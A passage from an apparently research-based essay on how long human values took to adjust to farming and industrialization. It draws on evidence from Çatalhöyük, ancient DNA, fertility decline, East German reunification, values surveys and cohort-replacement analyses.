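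Neither delay means inequality was inevitable. In *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin*, the average Gini is 0.210 for the early sites and 0.202 for the late ones. House sizes may not reflect some early inequality. In *Inequality persistence circa 5000 BCE*, Collins describes a study of skeletons from Europe's first farming communities, which found that the people who had been healthiest as children also had the richest graves.

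### Why property came early

Private property does not seem to have lagged in the same way. Bowles and Choi (2013), in *Coevolution of farming and private property during the early Holocene*, argue that it had to arrive together with farming.

They wanted to explain why anyone took up farming. Early farmers probably got no more food for an hour's work than foragers did, and they tended to be shorter and less healthy. Under foragers' sharing rules, a family that had cleared, sown and weeded a plot for months might have to give much of the harvest to neighbours who had not. Farming therefore made little sense without private property. It is obvious who owns a stored harvest or a tethered goat, but property was hard to maintain before farming because game moves about and wild plants are scattered, so claims to them are difficult to mark out or defend.

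Bowles and Choi simulated a population of small groups in which each person either farmed or foraged and followed a rule for dividing food. Some shared with everyone, some kept what was theirs, and some shared but joined together to punish anyone who refused to. People tended to copy whatever paid better, and groups with higher average returns won contests against their neighbours and spread their habits. When the researchers added past climate changes, the simulation closely matched the archaeological record of the transition to farming. They also pointed out that settled parents can raise more children than parents always on the move, so farming villages could grow even on a poor diet. Because the researchers built the model to explain this transition, the match is weaker support than a correct prediction would be. Bowles called the account an informed theory in a report by WWNO (2013).

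Some norms may have had to change along with farming, or slightly before it, for farming to spread. Farmers accepted family ownership of grain several thousand years before large, lasting differences in wealth became normal. It is therefore misleading to speak of a single lag between farming and values.

### Çatalhöyük: a farming town that stayed fairly equal

Çatalhöyük, on the Konya Plain in central Turkey, shows how long private stores and rough equality could coexist. People settled there shortly before 7000 BC and stayed for over a thousand years. The town had between several hundred and a few thousand residents, in mud-brick houses so tightly packed that many people crossed their neighbours' roofs and climbed down a ladder to get home. The 197 buildings that archaeologists have fully or partly uncovered follow much the same plan, with a hearth, storage space and burials under the floor,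 and none from the main period is clearly a palace or a public hall.

Ian Hodder, who directed the later excavations, called communities like this "aggressively egalitarian". Families stored their grain deep inside the house but displayed cattle horns in large rooms, where they probably feasted with people from other households. Teeth from the site suggest that people buried under the same floor were often not close relatives, so families may have raised one another's children.

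The millstones are the most direct evidence of what residents valued. A large one could last a century or more, and only about 30 per cent of households had one. When people left a house, they smashed its millstones long before the stones had worn out. The archaeologist Karen Wright sees this as a refusal to let such wealth pass between generations. The smashing may also have been part of closing a house, since residents usually took out the fittings and swept the floors before leaving.

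Inequality rose for a while. According to Bowles and Fochesato, the Gini coefficient for house sizes was 0.206 in about 6650 BC and averaged 0.499 between 6475 and 6150 BC, when households were putting more into their own flocks. One elaborate house, which had held two-thirds of the large millstones in Wright's study, burned with its contents inside. Archaeologists disagree about whether the fire was deliberate.

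Twiss, Bogaard and colleagues (2024), in *But some were more equal than others*, looked at food, tools, ornaments and burials as well as buildings. They found that households had similar access to staple foods. Income inequality was higher in the middle of the town's history, and residents may then have deliberately reduced it. The team found no evidence of lasting or institutional inequality. Other specialists disagree, starting with James Mellaart, the site's first excavator, who thought the buildings and burial gifts pointed to social ranks.

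Egalitarian customs at Çatalhöyük lasted for a millennium under farming, but it is less clear that this was a lag. The customs would have been out of date only if some other arrangement would have suited the town better. Land was plentiful on the plain, and a family that disliked how its neighbours behaved could take its sheep elsewhere, so the old values may still have suited the way people lived.

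### Did punishing gods come before or after large societies?

Researchers have also tried to date a change in religious values. In posts from 2010 collected in *Our Past*, Hanson argued that farming required people to do things that felt unnatural to foragers, and that belief in gods who punished wrongdoing helped give them the self-control to do so. If this belief made large farming societies possible, it should appear before or alongside them.

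In 2019, Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues reported in *Nature* that moralizing gods, meaning gods who punish people for wronging one another, appeared only after societies had become very large, typically with around a million people. They used Seshat, a historical database, to trace 414 societies in 30 regions over 10,000 years. On this account, belief in such gods lagged behind the growth of societies.

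Bret Beheim and colleagues then found that the database had no information about moralizing gods for 61 per cent of the entries, mostly from smaller societies. The original analysis had counted these blanks as evidence that people did not believe in such gods. When Beheim's group left the blanks out, or filled them in by standard statistical methods, belief in moralizing gods came first instead. Whitehouse and colleagues retracted their paper in 2021.

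The error matters for any attempt to measure a lag in values. Historians know about ancient beliefs mainly from writing, which usually arrives only once a society is large. Suppose people began to fear a punishing god in 1500 BC and scribes first mentioned him in 1000 BC. Treating the undocumented centuries as unbelief would date the belief 500 years too late. A larger sample wouldn't correct this, because the error runs in the same direction in society after society.

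The Seshat team recoded its evidence and revisited the question in 2022, with Peter Turchin leading one of the new analyses. The team again found that belief in supernatural punishment had not driven the growth of large societies. It attributed both the belief and the growth mainly to warfare, and secondarily to productive farming and herding. If that is right, the order in which they appeared is not very informative, since two effects of the same cause can appear in either order without one adjusting to the other.

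### Milk, a lag in genes

Milk drinking is a better-dated comparison, because both milk fat and DNA can survive for thousands of years. Most people's bodies stop making lactase, the enzyme that digests the sugar in milk, after childhood. Some adults keep making it, a trait called lactase persistence, which in Europe is largely due to a single genetic variant.

In a 2022 study in *Nature*, Richard Evershed and colleagues combined milk residues from pottery at more than 500 sites with DNA from over 1,700 ancient people. Farmers were using milk by about 7000 BC. The genetic variant that lets adults digest lactose first appears in Europe around 4700 BC and did not become common until around 1000 BC, some 6,000 years after dairying began.

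Natural selection takes thousands of years even when the advantage is large. If carriers of a variant leave 5 per cent more children in each generation, the variant takes about 140 generations, or some 3,600 years, to rise from one in 10,000 copies of the gene to one in ten. Values can spread faster because people can learn them from others within their own lifetime.

Even here it is hard to say when the lag began. Farmers could turn milk into cheese and yoghurt, which contain less lactose, and healthy adults without the variant can usually drink some milk with little more than discomfort. Evershed's team found that milk use did not explain well when the variant spread. Signs of famine and disease explained it better, perhaps because diarrhoea from milk can kill someone already starving or ill. So the strong need for the variant may have come long after the first dairy herds, just as the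 need for a new accident law came some time after the first factories.

### Converted foragers or new people?

Values in a region can change because the people there change their minds, or because other people take their place. Ancient DNA shows that both happened as farming spread.

In central Turkey, foragers seem to have become farmers themselves. Michal Feldman and colleagues reported in 2019 that early farmers at Boncuklu, a village a few miles from Çatalhöyük, got most of their ancestry from earlier foragers in the region, though only one forager skeleton was available for the comparison. But in most of Europe, farming came with migrants. The first farmers in Germany got roughly nine-tenths of their ancestry from Anatolia, the Asian part of Turkey. The share from local foragers rose over the next two thousand years, to about a fifth in many places, as the two populations mixed. When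 farming reached Britain in about 4000 BC, the island's foragers contributed little ancestry to the later population. In the eastern Baltic, foraging continued for about two thousand years after farmers settled central Europe.

We can't tell from Europe how fast foragers could take up farming values, because most of Europe's farmers were not descended from its foragers. Farming values spread there largely by selective fit, as the groups that held them had more children and moved into new land. The same process could also end a mismatch in a much faster economy. But DNA can't show what anyone believed. A forager's child raised in a farming village would have forager DNA but might have had entirely farming values.

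Migration also explains part of the delay in inequality. Kohler and colleagues suggest that European farmers could found new villages instead of competing for land in the old ones, which delayed the growth of large settlements by some 2,000 years. Another migration, from the steppe north of the Black Sea, began in about 3000 BC and again replaced much of the population. A graph of European inequality over these millennia therefore describes successive populations in the same place, rather than a gradual change in one people's values.

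### Slow values or a slow economy?

Wealth does not take thousands of years to pile up once families can pass it on. Bowles and Fochesato model a family's wealth as partly inherited and partly a matter of luck. Long-run inequality in their model is

σ² / (1 − β²),

where σ² measures the size of the luck and β is the fraction of a parent's advantage or disadvantage that passes to the child. Anthropologists' estimates from recent small societies put β at about 0.09 among people who farm with hoes and 0.55 among more intensive farmers. It follows from the same model that inequality moves towards its long-run level quickly, with the remaining distance shrinking to β² of its former size in each generation. When β is 0.55, three generations are enough to close 97 per cent of it. So a delay of millennia means either that the conditions for lasting wealth arrived late or that people kept β low on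 purpose, for example by smashing millstones.

When conditions changed suddenly, social arrangements sometimes changed within a couple of centuries. There is no reliable sign that the Chumash, who fished and foraged on islands off southern California, had hereditary leaders before about AD 1150. Then they began exporting shell beads to the mainland in large plank canoes that few households could afford. Within about 150 years the canoe owners had become an elite with hereditary chiefs, though nobody knows whether ordinary Chumash thought the chiefs legitimate. At Ban Non Wat in Bronze Age Thailand, families who controlled the trade in bronze had far richer burials than other people for about eight generations. The gap then closed, probably because bronze had become easier to get.

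Scarce land was probably the condition that mattered for farmers. While land is plentiful, a household's output depends on how many workers it has, and there is little point in hoarding fields. Bowles and Fochesato compared 90 early farming sites where labour limited production with 16 where land or another form of wealth did, leaving out places that already had states. The average Gini was 0.355 in the first group and 0.577 in the second. They attribute the shift mainly to the ox-drawn plough, which let one family work a much larger area. The plough's role is doubtful, since Kerig and colleagues found no jump in inequality when plough animals spread. But Kohler and colleagues also find that inequality was higher where land limited production, so the case for scarce land doesn't depend on the plough.

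Values may still have added to the delay. As people in the Levant took up farming, between about 9000 and 7300 BC, they made their graves plainer and more alike. The archaeologist Ian Kuijt thinks they were strengthening egalitarian rules because the new economy threatened them. Kohler and colleagues similarly infer that such rules held inequality down until settlements grew too large to enforce them. But the rules may have lasted because they were still useful, rather than out of inertia. In Bowles and Choi's simulation, groups that police sharing together do better on average than groups in which some people grab what they can, and tend to win contests against them. If real villages worked the same way, this advantage partly explains why equality lasted.

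Hanson argues that people never fully adapted to farming, in their genes or their culture, because ten thousand years was too short. He thinks many kept forager inclinations that farming societies had to suppress. These claims are hard to test with houses and graves, because people who obey a norm reluctantly leave the same evidence as people who believe in it.

Most of the delay seems to reflect slow economic change, with some resistance from older values. We can't tell how much resistance there was, because archaeological dates are too coarse to distinguish an adjustment that took one century from one that took five. Either would have been fast enough at the time, since at Hanson's estimate of 909 years per doubling, a farming economy grew by less than 50% in five centuries.

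## How long did values take to adjust to industry, and has the adjustment finished?

The effects of industry on values are easier to date than those of farming, because the move to industry left records such as factory rule books, parish registers and eventually opinion polls. The economy also grew faster, with Britain's output increasing several times over in the first hundred years of factories.

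Historians and sociologists have attributed many changes in values to industry. Four of these changes have at least rough dates: workers' acceptance of fixed hours, the fall in family size, approval of married women's paid work, and the decline of religion.

### Learning to work by the clock

Before factories, most English craftsmen worked by the task. A weaver with a piece of cloth to finish could idle on Monday if he worked late on Friday. *Time, Work-Discipline, and Industrial Capitalism* (Thompson, 1967) describes a pattern of hard work alternating with idleness wherever men controlled their own working lives. So many trades took Monday off that people called it Saint Monday. In the 1830s and 1840s, Staffordshire potters spent much of Monday and Tuesday drinking, then worked 14 or even 16 hours a day until Saturday.

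Irregular hours were no use to an employer who needed everyone at work at once. The ironmaster Crowley was one of the first to tackle the problem, in a rule book of about 1700 that ran to more than 100,000 words. A monitor recorded to the minute when each worker came and went. The working day was thirteen and a half hours, not counting time spent in taverns, smoking, singing or reading the news. Crowley had the official clock locked up because some clerks had been going by whichever clock suited them. Cotton mills imposed similar discipline some seventy years later, with machinery to set the pace.

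Workers first resisted the new hours and then began to bargain over them. In Thompson's account, masters taught the first generation of factory workers that time mattered, the second campaigned for a ten-hour day, and the third went on strike for overtime pay. Schools helped by drilling children in punctuality before they worked in a mill. By the later nineteenth century Saint Monday had become something of a privilege of better-paid craftsmen, though Sheffield's steel mills still observed it in 1874 and used the day to repair their machines. Counting from the first cotton mills to the 1870s gives a delay of about a century.

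Machines took much of that century to spread. The potters who kept Saint Monday worked in potteries without steam engines, where a late start on Monday mattered little if the pots were ready by Saturday. One former potter thought that an engine starting at six every Monday morning would have cured them of the habit. The custom still suited their workshops, so it is hard to call it a cultural lag.

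Thompson's critics have also questioned the starting date. Clocks were common in England and Wales well before the factories, and Thompson himself thought that most English parishes had a church clock by 1600. *Capital flows, itinerant laborers, and time* (Birth, 2022) calls his account incomplete and links clock-measured wages to flows of capital and the loss of seasonal rhythms in work. If the critics are right, people understood clock time long before industrial work required it, but became willing to sell their time by the hour only later. Workers who strike for overtime pay have accepted hourly wages, though they may not like them.

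### Smaller families

In England and Wales, couples who married in the 1860s had about six children on average, and those who married in the late 1920s had just over two. Births began to fall in the 1870s, about a century after the first cotton mills, and small families were normal by about 1930.

The delay looks shorter if it starts when large families stopped being financially worthwhile. Children in the early mills earned wages. Parliament restricted their hours from 1833 and made schooling compulsory in 1880, which made each child an expense rather than a source of income for several more years. Births were already falling by then, so by this count parents responded almost at once, and the small family took about fifty years to become normal. Parents may not have changed their values at all, since a couple who always wanted their children to do well might have had six when children cost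 little to raise, but only two once each needed years of school.

### Married women at work

The third case is easier to follow because pollsters asked Americans for decades whether they approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. Fewer than 20 per cent approved in 1945, and by 1998 fewer than 20 per cent disapproved. *Cultural Change as Learning* (Fernández, 2011) compares this change with the number of wives in paid work. Among white married women aged 25 to 44 who did not live on farms, about 2 per cent had paid work in 1880. The share rose by about one percentage point a decade until 1920, by five a decade until 1950 and by thirteen a decade until 1990, and then levelled off.

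Fernández explains this slow start and later rush as learning. In her model, nobody knows what a wife's job will do to her marriage and children in the long run. A woman takes a job if

*u*(*h* + *w*) − *u*(*h*) > *l* + E(*β*).

*h* is her husband's income, *w* is what she could earn, and *u* measures how much the household values what it can buy. On the right, *l* is her dislike of working, which she knows, and E(*β*) is her estimate of the long-run harm from working, which may be high or low. She bases the estimate on a hint passed down from her mother and on imprecise information about how many women worked in the previous generation.

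That second clue is nearly useless when almost every wife stays at home. If working actually does little harm, mothers' hints are slightly more encouraging, and somewhat more women take jobs. If the better hints shift the average woman by half a standard deviation, and personal dislike of work follows a bell curve, the effect depends on how many wives already work. When few do, the shift might raise their share from 0.5 to 2 per cent, which few people would notice. When working wives are common, the same shift raises their share from 31 to 50 per cent. Early generations therefore learn little, and later ones learn much more. Higher wages speed up the learning because they bring more women close to taking a job.

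Fernández set the model to match figures from 1980 to 2000, and it then reproduced the path since 1880 fairly well. In the model, wages alone explain most of the small rise before 1950. Between 1970 and 1990, the effect of wages on beliefs becomes critical.

She acknowledges there is no direct evidence that learning changed people's attitudes. An earlier model she describes produces a similar curve from social disapproval, which weakens as more women work. In a faster economy, disapproval could fade as quickly as women took jobs. But if wives held back because nobody knew how the children of working mothers would turn out, part of the delay was the time a child takes to grow up, and faster growth in output wouldn't shorten that.

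Approval doesn't seem to have lagged far behind behaviour. The census figures imply that about a fifth of these women had jobs in 1950, close to the share of the public that approved in 1945. If there was a long lag, it came between the growth of industry and these two changes.

### Four delays, and how firm they are

Religion is the most doubtful of the four cases. In the 2021 census, 46 per cent of people in England and Wales described themselves as Christian, down from 72 per cent twenty years earlier. The share was still falling some 250 years after the first mills. Ogburn might have left this case out, because he expected little of religion to change in response to technology.

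| Change | Pressure from industry begins | Most people have adjusted | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed working hours, Britain | about 1770 | 1870s | about 100 years |
| Small families, England and Wales | about 1770, or 1880 if schooling created the pressure | about 1930 | 160 years, or 50 |
| Approval of married women's paid work, United States | about 1880 | by 1998 | up to 120 years |
| Decline of religion, England and Wales | about 1770, if industry caused it | unfinished in 2021 | over 250 years, or no lag |

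The starting dates are the weak point, as they were for Ogburn's accident laws. Industry grew gradually, and the table uses 1880 mainly because Fernández's figures begin then. Even so, the first three delays all fall between about 50 and 150 years. At the recent doubling time of about 15 years, world output doubles more than three times in 50 years and nearly seven times in 100.

### When values moved first

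Another assumption behind the table, that industry changed before values did, does not hold for France, where family size fell first. French couples began to have fewer children in the late eighteenth century, when most French people still lived by farming, and roughly a hundred years before English couples did. By the 1870s, French women had about three and a half children on average and English women nearly five, although England was far more industrial.

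One explanation for France's early fertility decline is that the Catholic Church was losing influence over many French families even before the Revolution. Another is that revolutionary inheritance law, which divided property among all the children, gave peasants a reason to have fewer heirs. Neither explanation depends on factories, so the English decline may also owe something to ideas that spread from elsewhere. If so, the delay between the first mills and the English decline is partly a coincidence.

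Religion may also have changed before economies did. Ruck, Bentley and Lawson (2018), in *Religious change preceded economic change in the 20th century*, compared secularisation with income per person in about a hundred countries. Nobody ran worldwide surveys of values in 1910, so they used surveys taken since 1990 and let the answers of people born in each decade of the century stand for that decade. They combined answers to questions such as how important God was in a person's life into one measure of secularisation.

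They then tested whether a country's income predicted how secular it would be ten, twenty or thirty years later, once its earlier secularisation was taken into account. They also tested whether secularisation predicted later income, once earlier income was taken into account. Only the second prediction worked. A rise of one standard deviation in secularisation went with about $1,000 more income per person after ten years and $5,000 more after thirty, in 1990 dollars.

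Ruck and colleagues conclude that growth did not cause secularisation. They don't claim that secularisation caused growth, and one of their results counts against that idea. When they added a measure of tolerance, based on attitudes to divorce, abortion, homosexuality and suicide, tolerance predicted later income, and secularisation no longer did. They suggest that some other change may have driven both religion and income, with religion responding sooner.

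The scores may reflect people's age as well as their generation, since someone born in 1920 was at least 70 when surveyed. If people grow more religious as they age, the early decades will look more religious than they were. Ruck and colleagues tested whether differences between birth decades held steady from one survey to the next, and found no sign of change in about nine countries out of ten. This makes the scores more credible as a record of generations, but the surveys cover only 25 years, and Ruck and colleagues warn against reading the scores as what a survey in 1910 would have found.

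They also looked no more than thirty years ahead. If religion responds to industry with a century's delay, as the table would suggest, growth in the 1850s might explain secularisation in the 1950s, and their equations would miss it. The result is good evidence against a quick effect of growth on religion, but it does little to rule out a slow one.

One French exception and one disputed correlation do not refute Ogburn's narrower claim that most of the initial changes in modern societies are material. But these cases make it harder to assume that values have lagged wherever they differ from the economy. Some values may have changed for reasons unrelated to the economy, and some may have helped it grow, as property rules perhaps helped farming.

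### East Germany after 1990

A better measurement requires a sudden change with a known date, imposed on people who had not chosen it. German reunification comes close. The Allies divided the country after 1945 along lines that had little to do with Germans' beliefs, and average incomes in the two halves had been almost identical before the war. The East then spent about 45 years under communism. In 1988, an East German graduate took home 15 per cent more than a manual worker, compared with 70 per cent more in the West. In October 1990, the East adopted the West's political and economic system almost overnight.

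In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) used a large household survey that asked Germans in 1997 and 2002 who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care. Respondents could choose the state, private providers or a mixture. They counted as eastern anyone who had lived in the East before reunification, wherever that person lived when surveyed, and adjusted for differences in income, age, education and work.

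Easterners were clearly more likely to choose the state. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism longest, which suggests that the system had shaped their views. Migration alone would not explain why the difference was shrinking. About 3 million people left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and they may have been the ones who liked the state least, but their leaving would have produced a stable difference. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that the difference would almost disappear in 20 to 40 years, or one to two generations, if it kept shrinking at the same pace. They attributed about two-thirds of the change to people changing their minds and one-third to younger people replacing older ones.

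The pace did not last. The survey repeated its questions in 2017, and the figures for support during illness show what had happened.

| Year | Easterners more likely than westerners to choose the state, by |
|---|---|
| 1997 | 17.8 percentage points |
| 2002 | 11.3 points |
| 2017 | 9.8 points |

This difference would have vanished by about 2011 if it had kept shrinking as fast as it did in the first five years, but at the pace of the next fifteen it will last for another century. Views on unemployment converged faster, and a similar projection has them meeting by about 2025. People who answered in all three years showed no clear further convergence after 2002. Most of the later convergence came from one generation replacing another, and even that was incomplete. Germans born in the 1990s to eastern parents were still more likely than others to want the state to support families and the old,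 although they had never lived under communism.

Some of the difference may come from higher unemployment in the East rather than from the past, since people in places with high unemployment tend to want more from the state wherever they grew up. Westerners also became more favourable to the state on all five questions between 1997 and 2017, so the western views that easterners were adjusting to were themselves shifting, partly towards eastern ones.

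This is still the clearest measurement of how views adjust after a sudden change, though it covers only 27 years and one set of political views, and the change was more institutional than technological. Many adults changed their opinions within about a decade, but the remaining difference has lasted for at least a generation, so averaging the two periods would be misleading.

### Prosperity in childhood, values decades later

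The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart built a general theory around the slower kind of change. Beginning in the 1970s, he assumed that people care most about whatever is scarce and that their basic values mostly reflect the conditions in which they grew up. Someone raised amid hunger or war will therefore tend to put order and a secure income first, even after becoming comfortable. Someone raised in comfort will tend to take these more for granted and care more about free speech, self-expression and having a say. Inglehart called the first outlook materialist and the second postmaterialist.

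A boom keeps changing a society long after it begins. Suppose prosperity arrives in 1950 and shapes everyone who turns 18 from then on. If adults are spread evenly between 18 and 78, people with the new outlook make up half of all adults by 1980 and all of them only in 2010. Even if the economy stopped growing in 1960, average values would keep changing for another fifty years.

Western Europe broadly followed this pattern. In the early 1970s, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by about four to one in the six countries Inglehart first surveyed, with the largest majorities among the old. By about 2000 the two groups were roughly equal. Ruck and colleagues found steady differences between birth decades, which also fits his theory, but they found that growth did not predict secularisation, which counts against his view of what starts the process. East Germany fits less well, because many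 adults there changed their minds soon after reunification. Some values may be easier than others to revise in middle age.

Inglehart helped to build the World Values Survey to find out whether the pattern held outside the West. The survey began in 1981, and its eighth wave is dated 2024 to 2026. The first seven waves, with about 400,000 respondents in 76 countries, show that countries moved further apart on 27 of 40 questions about values between 1981 and 2022. This is evidence against the idea that prosperity pushes every society towards similar values, because countries should then have become more alike as they grew rich.

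Countries diverged most over personal freedom and obedience. The spread between countries more than doubled on whether homosexuality can be justified and grew by 42 per cent on whether children should learn obedience. When surveyors first asked, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the most recent answers, the figures were 18 and 49 per cent.

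Pakistan is still poor, so Inglehart could answer that prosperity has not yet had a chance to change values there. Hong Kong is harder for him to explain. Its income per person rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 between 2000 and 2020, much as Canada's did, but its acceptance of homosexuality rose less. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance went from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong and from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada. Hong Kong may be a couple of decades behind, since its 2020 score was approaching Canada's score in 2000, or its values may be changing in a different direction. Across the whole survey, richer European countries hold more distinctive values than poorer ones, but there is no clear link between wealth and distinctiveness in Asia or Africa. Several rich Middle Eastern countries have also stayed very religious, though one or two generations of wealth may be too few to show whether they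 will remain so.

Neighbouring countries have grown more alike in their values. This suggests that different regions will settle on different values, which weakens any estimate of lag that assumes everyone else will adopt current Western ones.

### Have values settled?

In some respects, the adjustment of values to industry looks finished, or at least paused. Few people in rich countries now dispute that a job has fixed hours, although people still argue about how many. The share of married American women with jobs stopped rising in about 1990, and disapproval of their working had become a minority view by the end of that decade.

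Other values are still changing. Western countries kept growing more tolerant of divorce and homosexuality through most of the survey's history, religion is still declining in England and Wales, and West Germans came to want more from the state. The divergence between countries has slowed. In 33 countries with data for each of the last three full decades, values grew more distinctive between the 1990s and the 2000s but showed no clear change after that. This is weak evidence that values are settling, because countries whose values change in the same direction at the same speed stay equally far apart. The pause is also short compared with the delays in the table, and results from the eighth wave could show that it has ended.

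Even where values have settled, they may not fit the industrial economy in every sense. Small families suit it by most practical measures. Parents can invest more in each child, women have more freedom to work, and people in low-fertility countries tend to be healthy, educated and long-lived. But a population without migration needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself, and roughly two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries where the average is lower.

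The answer is different if we judge by selective fit. If women have 1.4 children each, every generation is about two-thirds the size of the one before, and after four generations a generation is about a fifth of the original size. The values behind small families can last only if people from groups that have more children keep adopting them, which is one reason Hanson thinks modern culture is maladapted. The Amish of North America restrict their use of modern machines, have large families and keep most of their children in the faith, and their population doubles about every twenty years.

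## What sets the speed at which people's values change?

In the cases with usable dates, values took roughly 50 to 150 years to catch up with industrialization. That delay includes both the decades mills and schools took to spread and the time people then took to respond to them. In a much faster economy, the time people take to respond would limit how fast values change.

The adjustment time measures that response. It is the time in which values would close about 63 per cent of the distance to a target that stood still. The odd percentage comes from assuming that values close the same share of the remaining distance every year. If the starting distance is *D* and the adjustment time is *τ*, the distance left after *t* years is

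*D* × e^(−*t*/*τ*).

After one adjustment time 37 per cent of the distance remains, after two 14 per cent, and after three 5 per cent.

Several processes can close a cultural lag, and they run at very different speeds. In *Cultural Evolution*, Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026) argue that migration and economic change left people with inherited habits that no longer suited their surroundings, and that parents' teaching, borrowing from others and natural selection then reshaped those habits.

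### Selection among genes and among cultures

Natural selection can change values only if genes influence them and people with some of those genes have more children than others. Animal breeders predict the change with the equation *R* = *h*²*S*. *S* is how far parents, counted once for each child, differ from the average of their generation. *h*² is the share of the variation that comes from genes, and *R* is how far the children's average moves. Twin studies often put *h*² for religiousness or political outlook at around 0.4. If *S* is 0.1 standard deviations, a fairly strong link between a value and family size, the average moves by 0.04 standard deviations per generation. At that rate, it would take 25 generations, or about 600 years, for the average to move by one standard deviation, so that the typical person stands where only one in six stood before. People with the same value would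 also have to keep having larger families throughout that time.

Whole cultures can compete too, as when farmers outgrew and absorbed Europe's foragers. In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson estimated how fast this happens from anthropologists' records of New Guinea, where about 2 to 31 per cent of groups died out each generation. They concluded that a single useful custom would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way.

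Large families can change a society's values somewhat faster. If the Amish, who number about 400,000, kept growing at their recent pace while the rest of the United States stayed at about 340 million people, they would need nearly ten doublings, or almost two centuries, to match the rest of the population in size.

In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012), the archaeologist Charles Perreault compared changes in prehistoric artefacts with changes in animals' bodies. He found that culture changed faster, even after he allowed for the length of animals' generations. He also found that measuring over shorter intervals gives higher rates, because ups and downs that would cancel out over a century look like lasting change over a decade. East Germans' views on the state followed this pattern, converging on western ones quickly for five years and slowly for the next fifteen.

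In *The pace of modern culture* (2020), Ben Lambert and colleagues found that pop songs, novels, medical articles and cars changed about as fast as many wild animal populations. Much of this culture seemed subject to forces that pull new work back towards the norm. Neither Perreault nor Lambert's group measured values, so we can infer little from their results about how long a moral change takes, but the results are evidence against assuming that culture naturally changes fast.

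### Upbringing and the replacement of generations

Children pick up many of their values from parents, teachers and friends and, as Inglehart assumed, mostly keep them. A population's average view can then change without anybody changing their mind, as older people die and younger people with different views replace them. This is called cohort replacement, and the length of adult life limits its speed.

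In the earlier example of a boom that shapes everyone who turns 18 from 1950 on, 63 per cent of adults would hold the new view after 38 years. Children who learn from their elders usually won't adopt the new view fully. If each new adult starts halfway between the current average and the new view, the population's average takes 59 years to move as far. In models of when to follow tradition, children should copy their elders less when conditions change quickly, so the halfway figure is only an illustration.

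In real populations, values change both because young people replace those who die and because people change their minds. Researchers can separate the two effects by tracking people born in the same years across repeated surveys. In the invented example below, a fifth of the adults die over ten years and the same number of young people take their place.

| Group | Share of adults | Support at the start | Support ten years later |
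|---|---|---|---|
| Died during the decade | 20% | 10% | – |
| Adults throughout | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Came of age during the decade | 20% | – | 60% |

Average support rises 18 points, from 26 to 44 per cent. Replacement contributes 0.2 × (60 − 10) = 10 points, and changed minds contribute 0.8 × (40 − 30) = 8. In real data, the groups that remain also grow or shrink relative to one another, which adds a third term that is usually small.

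*Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change* (Keskintürk, 2026) applies this arithmetic to American support for laws against interracial marriage. The data come from the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans many of the same questions since 1972. Support fell from 37 per cent in the early 1970s to 16 per cent in the early 1990s. When the paper's results for the intervening periods are added up, replacement accounts for about 11 points of the fall and change among people born in the same years accounts for about 9.

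Some of the second figure may reflect ageing, the same difficulty that Ruck and colleagues faced with religion.

### Do adults change their minds?

Surveys that question different people each time can't show whether any one person has changed. Kiley and Vaisey's *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020) therefore uses the part of the General Social Survey that interviewed the same Americans three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. It examines 183 questions about beliefs and habits.

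Their test depends on what best predicts a person's third answer. If people revise their views and keep the new ones, the second answer should be a better guide than the first. If people have settled views and merely wobble around them, both earlier answers should be equally good guides. The two possibilities fit into one equation:

predicted third answer = *α* + *β*[*φ* × second answer + (1 − *φ*) × first answer].

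*α* is a constant, and *β* measures how predictable people are overall. A *φ* of 0.5 means views are settled, and a *φ* closer to 1 means at least some people have made lasting changes.

One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If their answers had only been fluctuating, about half of them, or 129, should have kept the second answer in the third interview. In fact 147 did. The extra 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, are the only sign of lasting change.

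Kiley and Vaisey found no sign of lasting change on 75 of the 183 survey questions, and they found it in no more than 5 per cent of respondents on any of the others. Most Americans seemed to have settled their views on gender, family and race by the time they turned 18. On 22 questions the amount of change clearly differed by age, and on most of these, people under about 30 changed more.

The method probably misses some change. It can't distinguish careless answers from wobbling, so they push *φ* towards 0.5. A more serious problem for estimating cultural lag is that the constant absorbs any shift that moves everybody equally in one direction. If every adult had become slightly and equally more tolerant over those four years, the test would not have detected it.

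Four years is also a short time to observe someone. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used six long-running panels and a model that allows for both early upbringing and later change, citing growing evidence that adults' attitudes shift after major life transitions. *Quantifying Change* measures how much people change, not only whether they do, and finds that most people change a little on most things. These findings can be reconciled if adults change noticeably, but more slowly than the population is replaced. For example, if 1 per cent of adults make a lasting change every two years, all in the same direction, 15 per cent will have done so after thirty years, while replacement would renew half the adult population in that time.

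### Same-sex marriage, the fast case

American opinion on same-sex marriage changed much faster than this. According to Burge (2019), support in the General Social Survey was 12.4 per cent in 1988, 29.6 per cent in 2004 and 46.4 per cent in 2010. In polls reported in Pew Research Center's *Growing Support for Gay Marriage* (2013), support rose from 33 per cent in 2003 to 49 per cent in 2013. In the 2013 poll, 14 per cent of all Americans said they had changed their minds and now supported it. That is almost as large as the 16-point rise, though some of them must have switched before 2003.

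Older people changed their views as well. The Society Pages' *Same Sex Different Attitudes* cites Pew figures showing that support rose over those ten years from 17 to 31 per cent among people born between 1928 and 1945, and from 51 to 70 per cent among people born after 1980.

Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, studied Americans' answers to a survey question about whether sex between two adults of the same sex is wrong. The share who answered "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8 per cent in 1973 to 58.3 per cent in 2018. Kranjac and Wagmiller estimated how strongly the answer depended on survey year and on birth year, and used the two results to separate the effect of people changing their minds from the effect of younger cohorts replacing older ones.

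| Period | Change within birth cohorts | Cohort replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 points | +4.8 points |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 points | +4.9 points |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 points | +8.2 points |

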